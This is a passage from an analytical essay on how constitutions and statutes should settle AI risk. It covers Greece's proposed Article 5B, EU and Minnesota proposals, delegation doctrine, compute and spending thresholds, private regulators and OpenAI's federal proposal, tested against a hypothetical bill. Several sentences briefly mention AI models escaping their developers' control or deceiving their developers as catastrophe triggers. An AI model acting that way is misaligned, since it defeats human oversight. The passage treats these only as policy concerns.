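The oldest objection is that entrenchment binds people who never agreed to it. Elster came to share much of this worry, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, whereas constitution-makers mostly bind other people. In Minnesota, for example, voters in 1898 ratified an amendment that made later amendments harder to ratify, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. They adopted it under the easier rule it replaced, and everyone who has voted on an amendment since has faced the harder one. Thomas Jefferson thought in 1789 that no generation had the right to bind later ones, and calculated that every constitution and law should expire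 after 19 years.

A good reply in defense of clause (d) is that today's majority would bind later generations far more tightly by allowing a catastrophe that ends self-government than by adopting a constitutional ban. But this reply applies only to irreversible dangers, so it does not support entrenching the revenue figure in clause (a).

The other main objection is that entrenchment fixes a judgment about a technology that changes quickly. Waldron's point about people who have honestly changed their minds is especially serious here because new evidence about AI arrives every few months. Under the Greek rules, a parliament that regretted an AI clause a year after adopting it could not change it for at least four more years.

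### Greece's Article 5B

The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented the AI clause in May 2026 as part of a large constitutional revision. In the English translation in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", ensuring that its risks are reduced and its advantages fully realised. In the Greek text, which Newsbeast prints as a new Article 5B, the advantages are to be used, but there is no equivalent of "full". Proto Thema's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* says the clause could instead go into the existing Article 5 or 5A.

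Mitsotakis told lawmakers from his party that the revision should take care of the world their children will live in, and that the constitution must place AI at the service of freedom and social well-being. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, called the changes a long-term guardrail on the use of AI. The Star also reports that some Greek constitutional experts want the law to require AI to serve democracy because large technology companies now hold enough data and power to escape effective public oversight. These are reasons to want some rule, but none of them is a specific practice that Article 5B would end.

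Parliament has 300 members, and Article 110 requires it to vote on a proposal twice, at least a month apart. On 27 July 2026, 161 members voted for the AI clause, 94 voted against and 39 answered "present", a form of abstention. On 16 September the result was 161 for, 95 against and 37 present.

The size of that majority determines how many votes the clause needs in the next parliament. Had it won three-fifths of all members, or 180 votes, in both ballots, the next parliament could have adopted it with 151. Because it won more than half but fewer than 180, the next parliament needs 180 votes to adopt it. If nineteen of the members who answered "present" had voted yes in both ballots, 151 would have been enough.

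All 33 of the government's proposals are in the same position, with between 158 and 161 votes each. The opposition objected less strongly to the AI proposal than to some of the others. On 16 September, for example, the proposal for a single six-year presidential term drew 134 votes against and only one "present". Proto Thema reports that the opposition as a whole refused to support key parts of the revision, so the vote on Article 5B may reflect relations between the parties more than their views on AI. Greece has to hold its next election by the summer of 2027, and the new parliament will decide on the final text, which may still change.

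### What a Greek court could strike down

Greek courts already refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the constitution, so they could use Article 5B in the same way. But it is hard to tell which statutes would conflict with it, because the sentence places a duty on AI, which cannot bear a legal duty. Article 5A is clearer, since it makes access to electronic information "an obligation of the State". A judge would probably read Article 5B as binding the state too, because otherwise it would have no effect, but the drafters did not write this into the text.

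On that reading, a statute that freed AI companies from every safety rule would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce risks, and a ban on all AI would be equally hard to reconcile with the duty to use its advantages. A court might also reject a law that made an AI system's welfare decisions binding and let no official correct them. But a claimant could challenge that law without Article 5B, because the constitution already makes respect for the value of the human being a primary obligation of the state. It also guarantees everyone in Greece full protection of their life and forbids private business to develop "at the expense of freedom and human dignity".

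Article 5B would not decide any clause of the test bill. Parliament could set the limit in clause (c) at 1 in 1,000 or at 1 in a million, or set no figure and rely on inspections, and in each case argue that it was reducing risks while using AI's advantages. It would be equally free to choose the figures in clauses (a) and (b). The ban in clause (d) reduces a risk but gives up an advantage, so both its supporters and its opponents could cite the article. Article 5B does not apply to clause (e), because it does not mention who makes or changes the rules.

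Article 5B might matter more when a company sues. Article 5 gives everyone a right to take part in economic life, which no revision may remove, and a company could invoke that right against a licence to train large models. The government could answer that reducing AI's risks is an aim of the constitution and not just a policy of the current majority. But the company could quote the other half of Article 5B, about advantages, and the judges would have to balance the two without guidance from the text. Montana's right to compute, by contrast, favours the company's side.

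Another proposal in the same revision would let the president, the prime minister or a majority of parliament send a bill to a special court before it becomes law. If the next parliament adopted both changes, judges could rule on an AI statute before any company had to obey it. They still couldn't act against a parliament that passed no AI statute, since there would be no bill to send them.

### The European Parliament and Minnesota

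The European Parliament's proposals are more specific but much further from becoming law. In November 2026, its members passed a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times. They proposed adding rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including protection of a person's identity and likeness, and "algorithmic transparency", or clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. An earlier committee draft also included protection against algorithmic discrimination and a principle of responsibility for harm that AI causes, as Таралеж's *ЕП* reports.

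The resolution is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU's treaties, so a binding change would in practice need the agreement of all 27 member states. That is a higher barrier than Article 5B faces.

A right to algorithmic transparency would help someone find out why a bank's software had refused her a loan, but not how much danger a frontier model posed to her, unless courts interpreted "decisions" very broadly. The principle of responsibility is closer to the test bill's concerns because it could make a company pay for a catastrophe, but it would apply only after people had died. For technologies that affect global security, the members called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

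Minnesota's proposal looks the most precise of the three. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would have added one sentence to the state constitution, under which the right to free speech "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Bomboy (2026) reports in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* that the bill went to a Senate committee after its introduction on 4 March. Its sponsors wanted voters to decide in that year's general election, but the only amendment listed for the November ballot in the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* concerned school funding.

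Senator Erin Maye Quade, one of the sponsors, was responding to a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide. The suit claimed that a Character.AI chatbot had taken an active part in his death, and the company argued that free speech protected the chatbot's words. A federal court rejected that argument, and the parties later settled. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the amendment on the grounds that AI is a tool and that the people who develop and use it keep their own rights. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute argued that state constitutions traditionally expand people's liberties, whereas this amendment would have reduced them.

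The proposed sentence doesn't settle the dispute between Maye Quade and Coleman. If it removes only the software's own right, companies lose nothing, because they can assert their own right or their users' rights. If it covers whatever people write with AI, a student who drafts a political leaflet with a chatbot loses the state constitution's protection. Either way, the First Amendment would still apply, so a company could still object to publishing the risk estimates that clause (c) depends on.

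### Vague clauses and precise ones

A drafter who reads Article 5B and decides to put figures in the constitution instead risks seeing them become outdated. Since 1791, the Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution has guaranteed a jury in federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars, which was once a substantial sum.

A figure about AI could become obsolete much faster. Suppose Greece wrote the 10²⁶ operations of clause (a) into its constitution, and better algorithms then halved the computation needed for a given capability each year. When the five-year wait ended, a company could build an equally capable model with about 3 per cent of that computation, and the constitutional rule would not cover it.

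The other clauses would become outdated at different rates. At 3 per cent inflation, the $1 billion in clause (b) would lose more than half its value in 30 years, while the figure of 50 deaths would mean the same. Clause (c) expresses how much danger people will accept, so new algorithms wouldn't make it obsolete, though new evidence about AI's benefits might change people's minds. Clause (d) contains no number, but its wording could still become outdated. If AI systems came to do most of the work of designing their successors, it might be unclear whether "human approval at each stage" required four decisions or four thousand.

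The Greek government evidently sees the problem, because it wants to remove other details from the constitution. One of its proposals would cut detailed wording from the articles on freedom of expression. Another would move the list of people who may not stand for parliament into ordinary law and keep only general principles in the constitution.

Vagueness also has drawbacks, however. A vague clause may do nothing, or judges may later use it in ways its drafters did not foresee. The European governments that agreed in 1950 to protect private and family life were not thinking about carbon budgets, yet judges relied on that right to decide the Swiss climate case. Greek judges could do something similar with Article 5B after a serious accident. A vague clause may therefore have little effect when a parliament adopts it but a large one 30 years later, when judges decide what it means. Anyone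 persuaded by Waldron should worry more about this judicial discretion than about empty symbolism.

Konstantinos Komaitis, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, worries mainly that AI clauses will be symbolic, and writes in To Vima that constitutions are not technology roadmaps. He would replace general references to AI with duties that courts can enforce. People could challenge decisions that AI systems make about them, a human official would remain answerable for each decision, and independent bodies could audit the systems. These duties improve on Article 5B because they are definite enough for a judge to apply and contain no figures or technical terms that would soon go out of date. But Komaitis is mostly concerned with governments' use of AI in decisions about welfare, taxes or policing. The duties he proposes would not stop a private company from training a model that might escape its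 control.

### Fixing who decides

If definite duties last longer than figures, a constitution might do better to settle who makes decisions about AI and let them choose the criteria. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose an ambitious version of this idea, treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and companies. They are describing the systems' effects on society, much as lawyers treat a corporation as an actor without supposing that it has a mind. They think heavy-handed regulation will probably fail because it becomes outdated, and want to divide power over AI as James Madison and others divided power in the American constitution.

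Some powers in their scheme are central. Independent oversight bodies could compel companies to hand over evidence, for instance, and the state would build its own AI infrastructure so that it didn't depend on companies. Other powers are dispersed. Communities could refuse to have AI systems deployed locally, and open-source, public and private developers would compete. Any authority to let AI systems make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it.

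The scheme suits some parts of the test bill better than others. An oversight body that could demand evidence would make clause (c) much easier to enforce, whatever figure the legislature chose. The scheme suits clause (d) best, because requiring human approval for each successor determines who holds a power rather than how much risk is tolerable.

The dispersed powers are less suitable for catastrophic risk. A town can keep an AI system out of its schools, but its veto doesn't protect it from a model trained a thousand miles away. Competition among many developers keeps any one from dominating, but it also makes an accident more likely. If each developer were at the limit in clause (c) and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 100 with a hundred developers, compared with 1 in 1,250 with eight. Expiry dates can also be dangerous. Letting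 a permission expire is cautious because AI systems lose an authority, but if the limit in clause (c) expired because a divided legislature failed to renew it, companies would have no limit.

The scheme also has to fix criteria. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would bar AI from some decisions altogether, and suggest criminal sentencing and asylum as examples. They also want people to be able to override AI systems in "high-stakes" areas. Someone has to define those areas, and a list in a constitution could become outdated, just as a figure could. They warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall. Their argument is conceptual, and no country has tested the scheme as a whole.

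The Greek constitution already contains a more modest model. Its Article 9A gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data and requires an independent authority to secure it, but leaves the authority's organisation and work to ordinary law. An AI article along the same lines might have three parts:

- Parliament sets, by statute, the highest risk of catastrophe that AI developers may impose on the public.
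- After each general election it votes on that limit again, and the old limit stays in force until it does.
- An independent authority checks whether developers keep to the limit.

A court could apply this article without choosing a figure, because judges can tell whether a vote took place and whether the authority exists. The article also avoids the danger of an expiring limit. Holmes's defence of entrenched procedures applies well to it, and the objection about consent is much weaker because each new majority can choose its own level of risk. Parliament would still have to define a catastrophe in the statute.

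The weakness is that a majority could vote for a limit of 1 in 2 and still comply with the text. The constitution could add an outer bound of, say, 1 in 100. That would put a number back into the text, but it should rarely need revising because it would exclude only limits that hardly anyone defends.

The article also wouldn't stop a frightened or heavily lobbied parliament from loosening the limit overnight. The Greek proposal on who may stand for parliament addresses a similar problem, since members have an interest in the rules about their own seats. Under that proposal, a new law on eligibility would apply only from the election after next, unless two-thirds of parliament agreed to apply it at once. Clause (c) could similarly delay a looser limit until after the next election, unless two-thirds of members wanted it sooner, and let a stricter one take effect immediately. An ordinary majority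 could still relax the limit, but voters would have a chance to replace that majority before companies could use the change.

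## What a statute must settle and what it may delegate

If a constitution requires parliament to limit catastrophic risk by statute, parliament can respond with one sentence that forbids "unacceptable risk" and lets an agency define it. The agency then chooses whether the limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. This is delegation, a legislature's transfer of the power to set or update criteria to an agency, a standards body or a company. Some delegation is unavoidable because no assembly can rewrite a law each time a training method changes. But Waldron's argument for legislatures depends on citizens having an equal share in choosing the people who vote on the law. Delegation weakens that argument because citizens have no such share in choosing the official who sets the limit.

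Legal systems therefore limit what a legislature may hand over. The American, European and German limits can give different results for the same bill.

### Three legal tests

American federal courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of a power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies but had not set a rate or a maximum. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2 per cent of a company's projected revenue.

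Six of the nine justices rejected the challengers' argument that a law for raising money must contain a number. They read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, and pointed out that a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but hardly limit the agency. In their view, Congress has to state the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power clearly enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance when the power covers the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter.

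The test is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under this doctrine, both in 1935, and one of them let the president ban oil shipments without giving any criterion for doing so. The Court later upheld a law telling an agency to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". A Cato Institute article (2025) objects that judges have no way to measure how much guidance is enough, and that legislators have used the test's leniency to avoid responsibility.

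Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation* suggests that the major questions doctrine now does more than the nondelegation doctrine to restrain agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not given an agency power over matters of great economic and political significance unless the statute clearly says so. Del Terzo (2026) discusses the February 2026 ruling against President Trump's tariffs in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* and considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

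The European Union's rule is stricter as written. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a law authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the law, but only in its non-essential elements. The law must also define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. In a 2012 case about EU sea-border patrols, the Court of Justice held that the legislature itself must make the political choices that involve weighing conflicting interests. It added that some interferences with fundamental rights are serious enough to require the legislature's involvement.

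Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed the essential-matters doctrine, under which parliament must itself decide the questions that matter most for people's basic rights. In a 1978 case about a new type of nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the court held that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, but that the statute could set the level of safety by requiring the precautions necessary "according to the state of science and technology". Fixed figures in a statute might have held safety back as knowledge improved. In 2021, however, the court ruled that parliament had to set Germany's post-2030 limits on greenhouse gas emissions itself or give the government detailed criteria for setting them. Even a parliamentary vote approving the government's figures would not have been enough, because the court wanted the public debate that comes with making a law.

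### The test bill under the three tests

Clause (a) sets the computation and revenue figures that determine which companies are covered, the sort of detail that all three systems let a legislature delegate. Yet it is the clause most likely to cause trouble, because clause (e) lets an agency revise the figures but does not say for what purpose. The agency could raise the computation figure because models had changed or because it wanted to help a struggling local company, and a court would have little basis for deciding whether the revision was proper. American judges might infer a purpose from the rest of the bill, but Article 290 requires an explicit one, as does Article 80 of the German constitution.

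The legislature could tell the agency to keep the computation threshold at a level that covers the most capable models. The revenue threshold needs a separate instruction because it exists to spare small firms. How much danger to tolerate for their sake is a value judgment, which advances in technology do not make obsolete.

Clause (c) as written passes all three tests, because the legislature itself chose the figure of 1 in 10,000. If the clause had instead told the agency to set whatever limit was "requisite to protect the public from catastrophe", American courts would probably accept it, since the air-quality law has similar wording. The agency could then make the most important value judgment in the bill. EU judges would have good reason to reject such a clause, because choosing the limit means weighing some people's safety against other people's benefits.

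The German result is harder to predict. The limit resembles the emissions amounts, because both settle how much of a danger people must accept, and a scientific discovery alone would not show that either was wrong. But the Kalkar ruling also concerned the risk of a catastrophe, and the court did not require a numerical limit. It accepted that citizens must live with some remaining risk from a technology parliament has approved. The German parliament might therefore satisfy the court by voting to allow frontier AI and requiring precautions that match the state of science.

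A statute that sets a number can also delegate power without appearing to, because whoever estimates the probability of a catastrophe can change the result by choosing different assumptions. The argument rejected in *Consumers' Research*, that a number keeps the power with Congress, would not account for this.

The three systems also differ on who may receive the power in clause (e). In the EU it can go only to the Commission, and EU laws normally let the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, revoke it or block a particular use. In Germany it must go first to the government or a minister, who answer to a parliament. Congress may give it to an agency, but SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, left open whether he would decide differently about an independent agency with power to make policy.

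Congress cannot copy the European veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an executive decision only by making a new law, which normally needs both houses and the president's signature. Congress may therefore find it hard to respond if it dislikes what an agency has done with clause (a), which is a reason to give careful instructions at the start.

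### A European threshold and a Californian one

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation to identify the models of most concern, but they divide responsibility between legislators and officials differently.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities; the company may argue that it poses no systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model |
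| Models below it | The Commission may designate one if its capabilities or impact are equivalent | Not covered |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |
| Role of officials | Amend the threshold to keep up with the state of the art | Recommend changes to the legislature every year |

The European design is faster. If a new algorithm made small models as capable as large ones, the Commission could lower the threshold, and the change would take effect after three months of scrutiny, or six if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The Commission could also act against a single model without changing the threshold. Article 51 ties amendments to the state of the art, so a company could ask a court to annul one made for another reason, such as helping European firms.

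This speed leaves legislators with less control. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, Parliament could block the change only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, voted against it. An amendment that 300 members opposed and 200 supported would therefore still take effect unless the Council blocked it.

In California, the existing threshold stays until legislators vote to change it. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. If it recommended a lower threshold then, the legislature might pass a bill in September 2027, and the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, a year after the recommendation. Despite the delay, this process lets voters see which legislators supported the threshold and lets companies plan around it.

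The statutes also differ on which harms count. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, and requires the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The department reviews each year who the law covers, but that review does not extend to this definition. This fits the view that officials should track technology while legislators decide which harms are intolerable, but it also means no official has to tell legislators when the list becomes too short.

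The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can cover dangers that nobody listed, such as a model that disrupts a national election. But it leaves the Commission, and the companies that write their own criteria for acceptable risk, to decide how serious an effect has to be.

### How computation drifts from danger

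Both laws use computation, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for danger, which is hard to measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why this proxy is becoming less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models in mathematics and coding, although OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so more and more ordinary models will cross any fixed threshold.

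The computation is also becoming harder to count. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and an older model uses another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate the training data. The new model exceeds the threshold in clause (a) only if the operations used to generate the data count. Similar questions arise about failed training runs and models that continue to learn after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such uncertainties to stay just below the threshold. Clause (e) lets the agency revise the figures but doesn't mention how to count operations, so companies might choose their own method first and leave the agency to object later.

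A law could avoid proxies by covering only models found to have a dangerous capability, such as skill at deceiving their developers, but this would give companies a reason not to look for such capabilities.

Drift in a threshold matters less when crossing it has minor consequences. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a national register of the largest models that she proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained a model, what tests they had done and what dangers they knew of. The threshold would initially be set just above the largest model then available. Hadfield chose that level because the government lacks knowledge of models beyond it, not because danger begins there. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would only have to do some extra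 paperwork.

However, the register could become more powerful than that. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could halt its use by suspending the registration if they found significant enough risks. Deciding which risks are significant enough involves the same value judgment as clause (c). If a legislature wanted to make that judgment itself, it would have to state the grounds for suspension in the statute and let the developer appeal.

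### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies by how much they spend. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where the safety of a product depends on how the bank runs its whole business and can change overnight. Drugs, by contrast, stay much the same once they leave the factory, so regulators approve each one separately.

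This approach would cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might also connect a capable model with little knowledge of biology to a weaker one with a great deal. The law would also no longer have to define when an updated model counts as a new one, since the company could report on all its systems at regular intervals.

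Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a computation threshold, and legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods. This makes it practical for the legislature to decide coverage itself. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

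Proponents of a spending threshold concede that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders. If a firm could build a model useful for making biological weapons with $50 million, a threshold of $1 billion would not cover it. Spending, too, is only a proxy for danger, and the amount needed to build a dangerous model falls as research becomes cheaper. By choosing the threshold, the legislature decides how much danger from smaller firms to leave to other laws, and it should make that choice openly.

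Clause (a) requires both a large model and high revenue, so it has some of the drawbacks of each approach. The bill does not cover a company that spends billions of investors' money on research but sells little, or a rich company that relies on many small models.

### General standards before detailed rules

Once a law has identified the companies it covers, it has to set out their duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad standards, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test models by a particular method. Specific rules are easier for companies to follow and cheaper for regulators to enforce, but they soon go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Broad standards adapt to new dangers but leave companies less certain whether they are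 complying.

Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with broad standards and moving towards rules as knowledge improved. They reasoned that developers know the most about safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's plan than at writing one. They therefore made their recommendation conditional on regulators and outside experts closely watching how companies apply the standards, and on governments urgently building up their expertise.

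Legislators have since followed the recommendation more fully than they have met its conditions. The AI Act gives the Commission some means of supervising companies, but California doesn't require independent audits of the safety frameworks that large developers write for themselves.

Without that supervision, a broad standard such as "frontier AI must be safe" lets the company decide first what "safe" means, and the regulator may not learn of its interpretation until the model is in use. The legislature can keep more control by requiring the company to explain its interpretation in advance and giving the regulator power to reject it. It could also ask the regulator to report each year which interpretations it had accepted, so that legislators could turn the ones they liked into rules and forbid the others.

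### Licensed private regulators

If the government can't hire enough experts, private organisations might do part of the regulator's work. Hadfield favours regulatory markets, in which the state licenses private companies to provide regulation. In the version she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, AI companies would have to choose a regulator but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient.

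Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the scheme voluntary and adds a reward:

1. A public commission licenses several private regulators.
2. Each one publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them and audits those developers every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
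4. The developer loses that protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private regulator withdraws its certificate.

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator that was careless with their rivals.

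The threat to revoke a regulator's licence is less credible if that regulator certifies most of the industry. Revocation would expose careful companies to lawsuits along with careless ones, so the commission might hesitate. Ball admits revocation is a blunt instrument. He also suggests that legislators could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents. That could work for fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but a regulator of catastrophic risk could meet its target every year until a catastrophe occurred.

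Under Ball's design, private regulators would decide how careful a developer has to be, and the commission would have no broad power to make rules for those regulators. People outside the industry would bear the consequences. If a criminal used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could not sue the developer, even though she had never agreed to the scheme or helped choose the regulator. Ball thinks such lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology as widely used as electricity, and that judges and juries would set unpredictable standards. That is a reason for a legislature to change the liability rules, but it doesn't show that private bodies should choose the new standard of care.

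One of Ball's variations would keep more of the decision in the statute by limiting the protection to harm below a set size, for example $500 million of damage or a certain number of deaths. The legislature would have to choose figures like those in clause (b), and victims of a catastrophe could still sue.

American constitutional law might also be an obstacle. In the FCC case, a private company owned by an association of telecommunications firms estimated how much money the fund would need. The Supreme Court allowed this because a private body's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency gave it readily (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Ball's regulators, however, would grant and withdraw legal protection themselves. A court might accept this because joining is voluntary, or object because the certificates limit the rights of people who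 never joined. Related challenges to a private horse-racing authority were still pending in September 2026. Requiring the commission to approve each certificate would make the scheme safer in court but slower, and a commission without its own experts would probably approve whatever it received.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw a different lesson from the shortage of public expertise. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate later. Nobody knows what future systems will do, and it takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and arrange to share secret information. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would act too late or regulate badly in a panic.

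Their immediate proposals include reports to the government, published safety policies, protection for whistleblowers and, later, independent audits. They argue that these measures place little burden on companies. An abandoned federal reporting rule, for instance, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a legislature could decide today that companies will need a licence once government tests show that a model can escape from a secure computer system.

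They would let an agency define "frontier model", and they use SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, to show why. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another bill to respond. The $6 million is only part of what it cost to develop the model, so the comparison is weaker than it looks, but it still shows how quickly a sensible threshold can become doubtful.

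Winter and Bullock accept that an agency answers to voters less directly than a legislature does, so they would limit its powers and keep it responsive to Congress and the White House. That trade-off is reasonable for defining a frontier model, which is mostly a technical matter. It works less well for their larger question of when real regulation should begin. They would wait until an "intolerable risk" made the need clear, but people who disagree about clause (c) will also disagree about whether that has happened. Until then, the public bears whatever risk the companies create, and legislators have accepted that risk without voting on it.

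A rule with a stated condition best solves this problem, because the legislature has to choose the condition in advance. A legislature that can't agree on a condition could at least require that it receive a public report from the agency each year and then vote on whether to go beyond gathering information.

### What OpenAI would have Congress decide

Companies that a federal law would regulate have also proposed designs for it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. It asks Congress to require developers to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every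 year. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would have to submit it for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that now tests models by voluntary agreement. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

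OpenAI would clearly benefit from these terms, because it would gain a single national law and keep the right to release its models whatever CAISI found. Some of its other proposals, including the audits, would cost it money. It also opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, a position less favourable to developers than Ball's scheme. OpenAI also makes the fair point that CAISI needs staff, funding and experience before it takes on more power.

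Still, the design doesn't match OpenAI's statement about democratic government. Congress would decide which risks a company must study and what it must publish, but not how much risk is too much. A developer would only have to explain why the remaining risk was "appropriately managed". If CAISI estimated that a model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a hundred times the limit in clause (c), the company could publish the estimate, disagree with it and release the model. Customers might object and victims could sue afterwards, but no elected body would have decided whether to accept that risk.

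Congress could keep most of OpenAI's design and change that part. The statute could set a level of risk above which a release needs approval from an official whom elected politicians can dismiss. The rule on deadlines would also need to change. Suppose CAISI had enough staff to evaluate four models in the time allowed and developers submitted six. Two would go on sale without an evaluation. A Congress that wanted weaker oversight could therefore get it by cutting CAISI's budget, without any member voting for a looser standard.

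## Which legislature decides and who has no vote in it

OpenAI wants Congress to decide how the United States manages the risks of frontier AI. But about 96 per cent of the people a worldwide catastrophe could kill live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress. If Congress enacted the limit in clause (c), those people would live with a danger that others had accepted for them.

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote. If Americans held a referendum on whether foreigners should help choose the limit, someone would first have to decide whether foreigners could vote in that referendum. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Waldron's argument for legislatures does not solve it, because he assumes a society that already knows who its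 voters are.

### Everyone affected or everyone subject to the law

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes the two leading answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone the decision affects, and to nobody else. The all-subjected principle gives it to everyone who is subject to the decision. A third, less popular answer gives it to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

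Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He pointed out that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, so the principle has to include everyone whom any available decision might affect. He concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. He also considered more practical alternatives, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate them.

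Goodin's conclusion seems absurd for a decision about school hours in Ohio, but much less so for one about a model trained in California whose failure could kill people in every country. If everyone alive had a vote on clause (c), Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes.

However, being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to share in it. Nozick imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The comparison is imperfect, because a rejected suitor loses nothing he had a right to, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would lose their lives. Still, it suggests that outsiders can claim protection from serious danger, but not necessarily a share in every decision about AI.

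Claudio López-Guerra used the all-subjected principle to argue that permanent expatriates should lose the vote and long-term foreign residents should gain it. Arash Abizadeh applied a similar principle to borders, arguing that a state owes foreigners a say in its border policy because it uses force, or the threat of force, to keep them out.

The test bill applies to companies, and a farmer in Kenya does not have to obey any of its clauses. Under the all-subjected principle, she therefore gets no say, although a failure could kill her. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so the principle might give an American developer a claim to be heard in Brussels. If the country where a model is trained passes no AI law, no one is subject to a new law, and the principle does not address the danger.

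Valentini doubts that either principle is a general solution, because democracy is itself justified by other values, including equality, peace and security. That seems right for frontier AI. National voters can decide most details of a national law, but a danger to people abroad needs some limit that doesn't depend on those voters' goodwill.

### People who are not yet born

Future generations are in a worse position than foreigners, whose governments can at least complain. At about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born over the next 63 years as are alive today. None of them can vote on clause (c) or remove the legislators who passed it.

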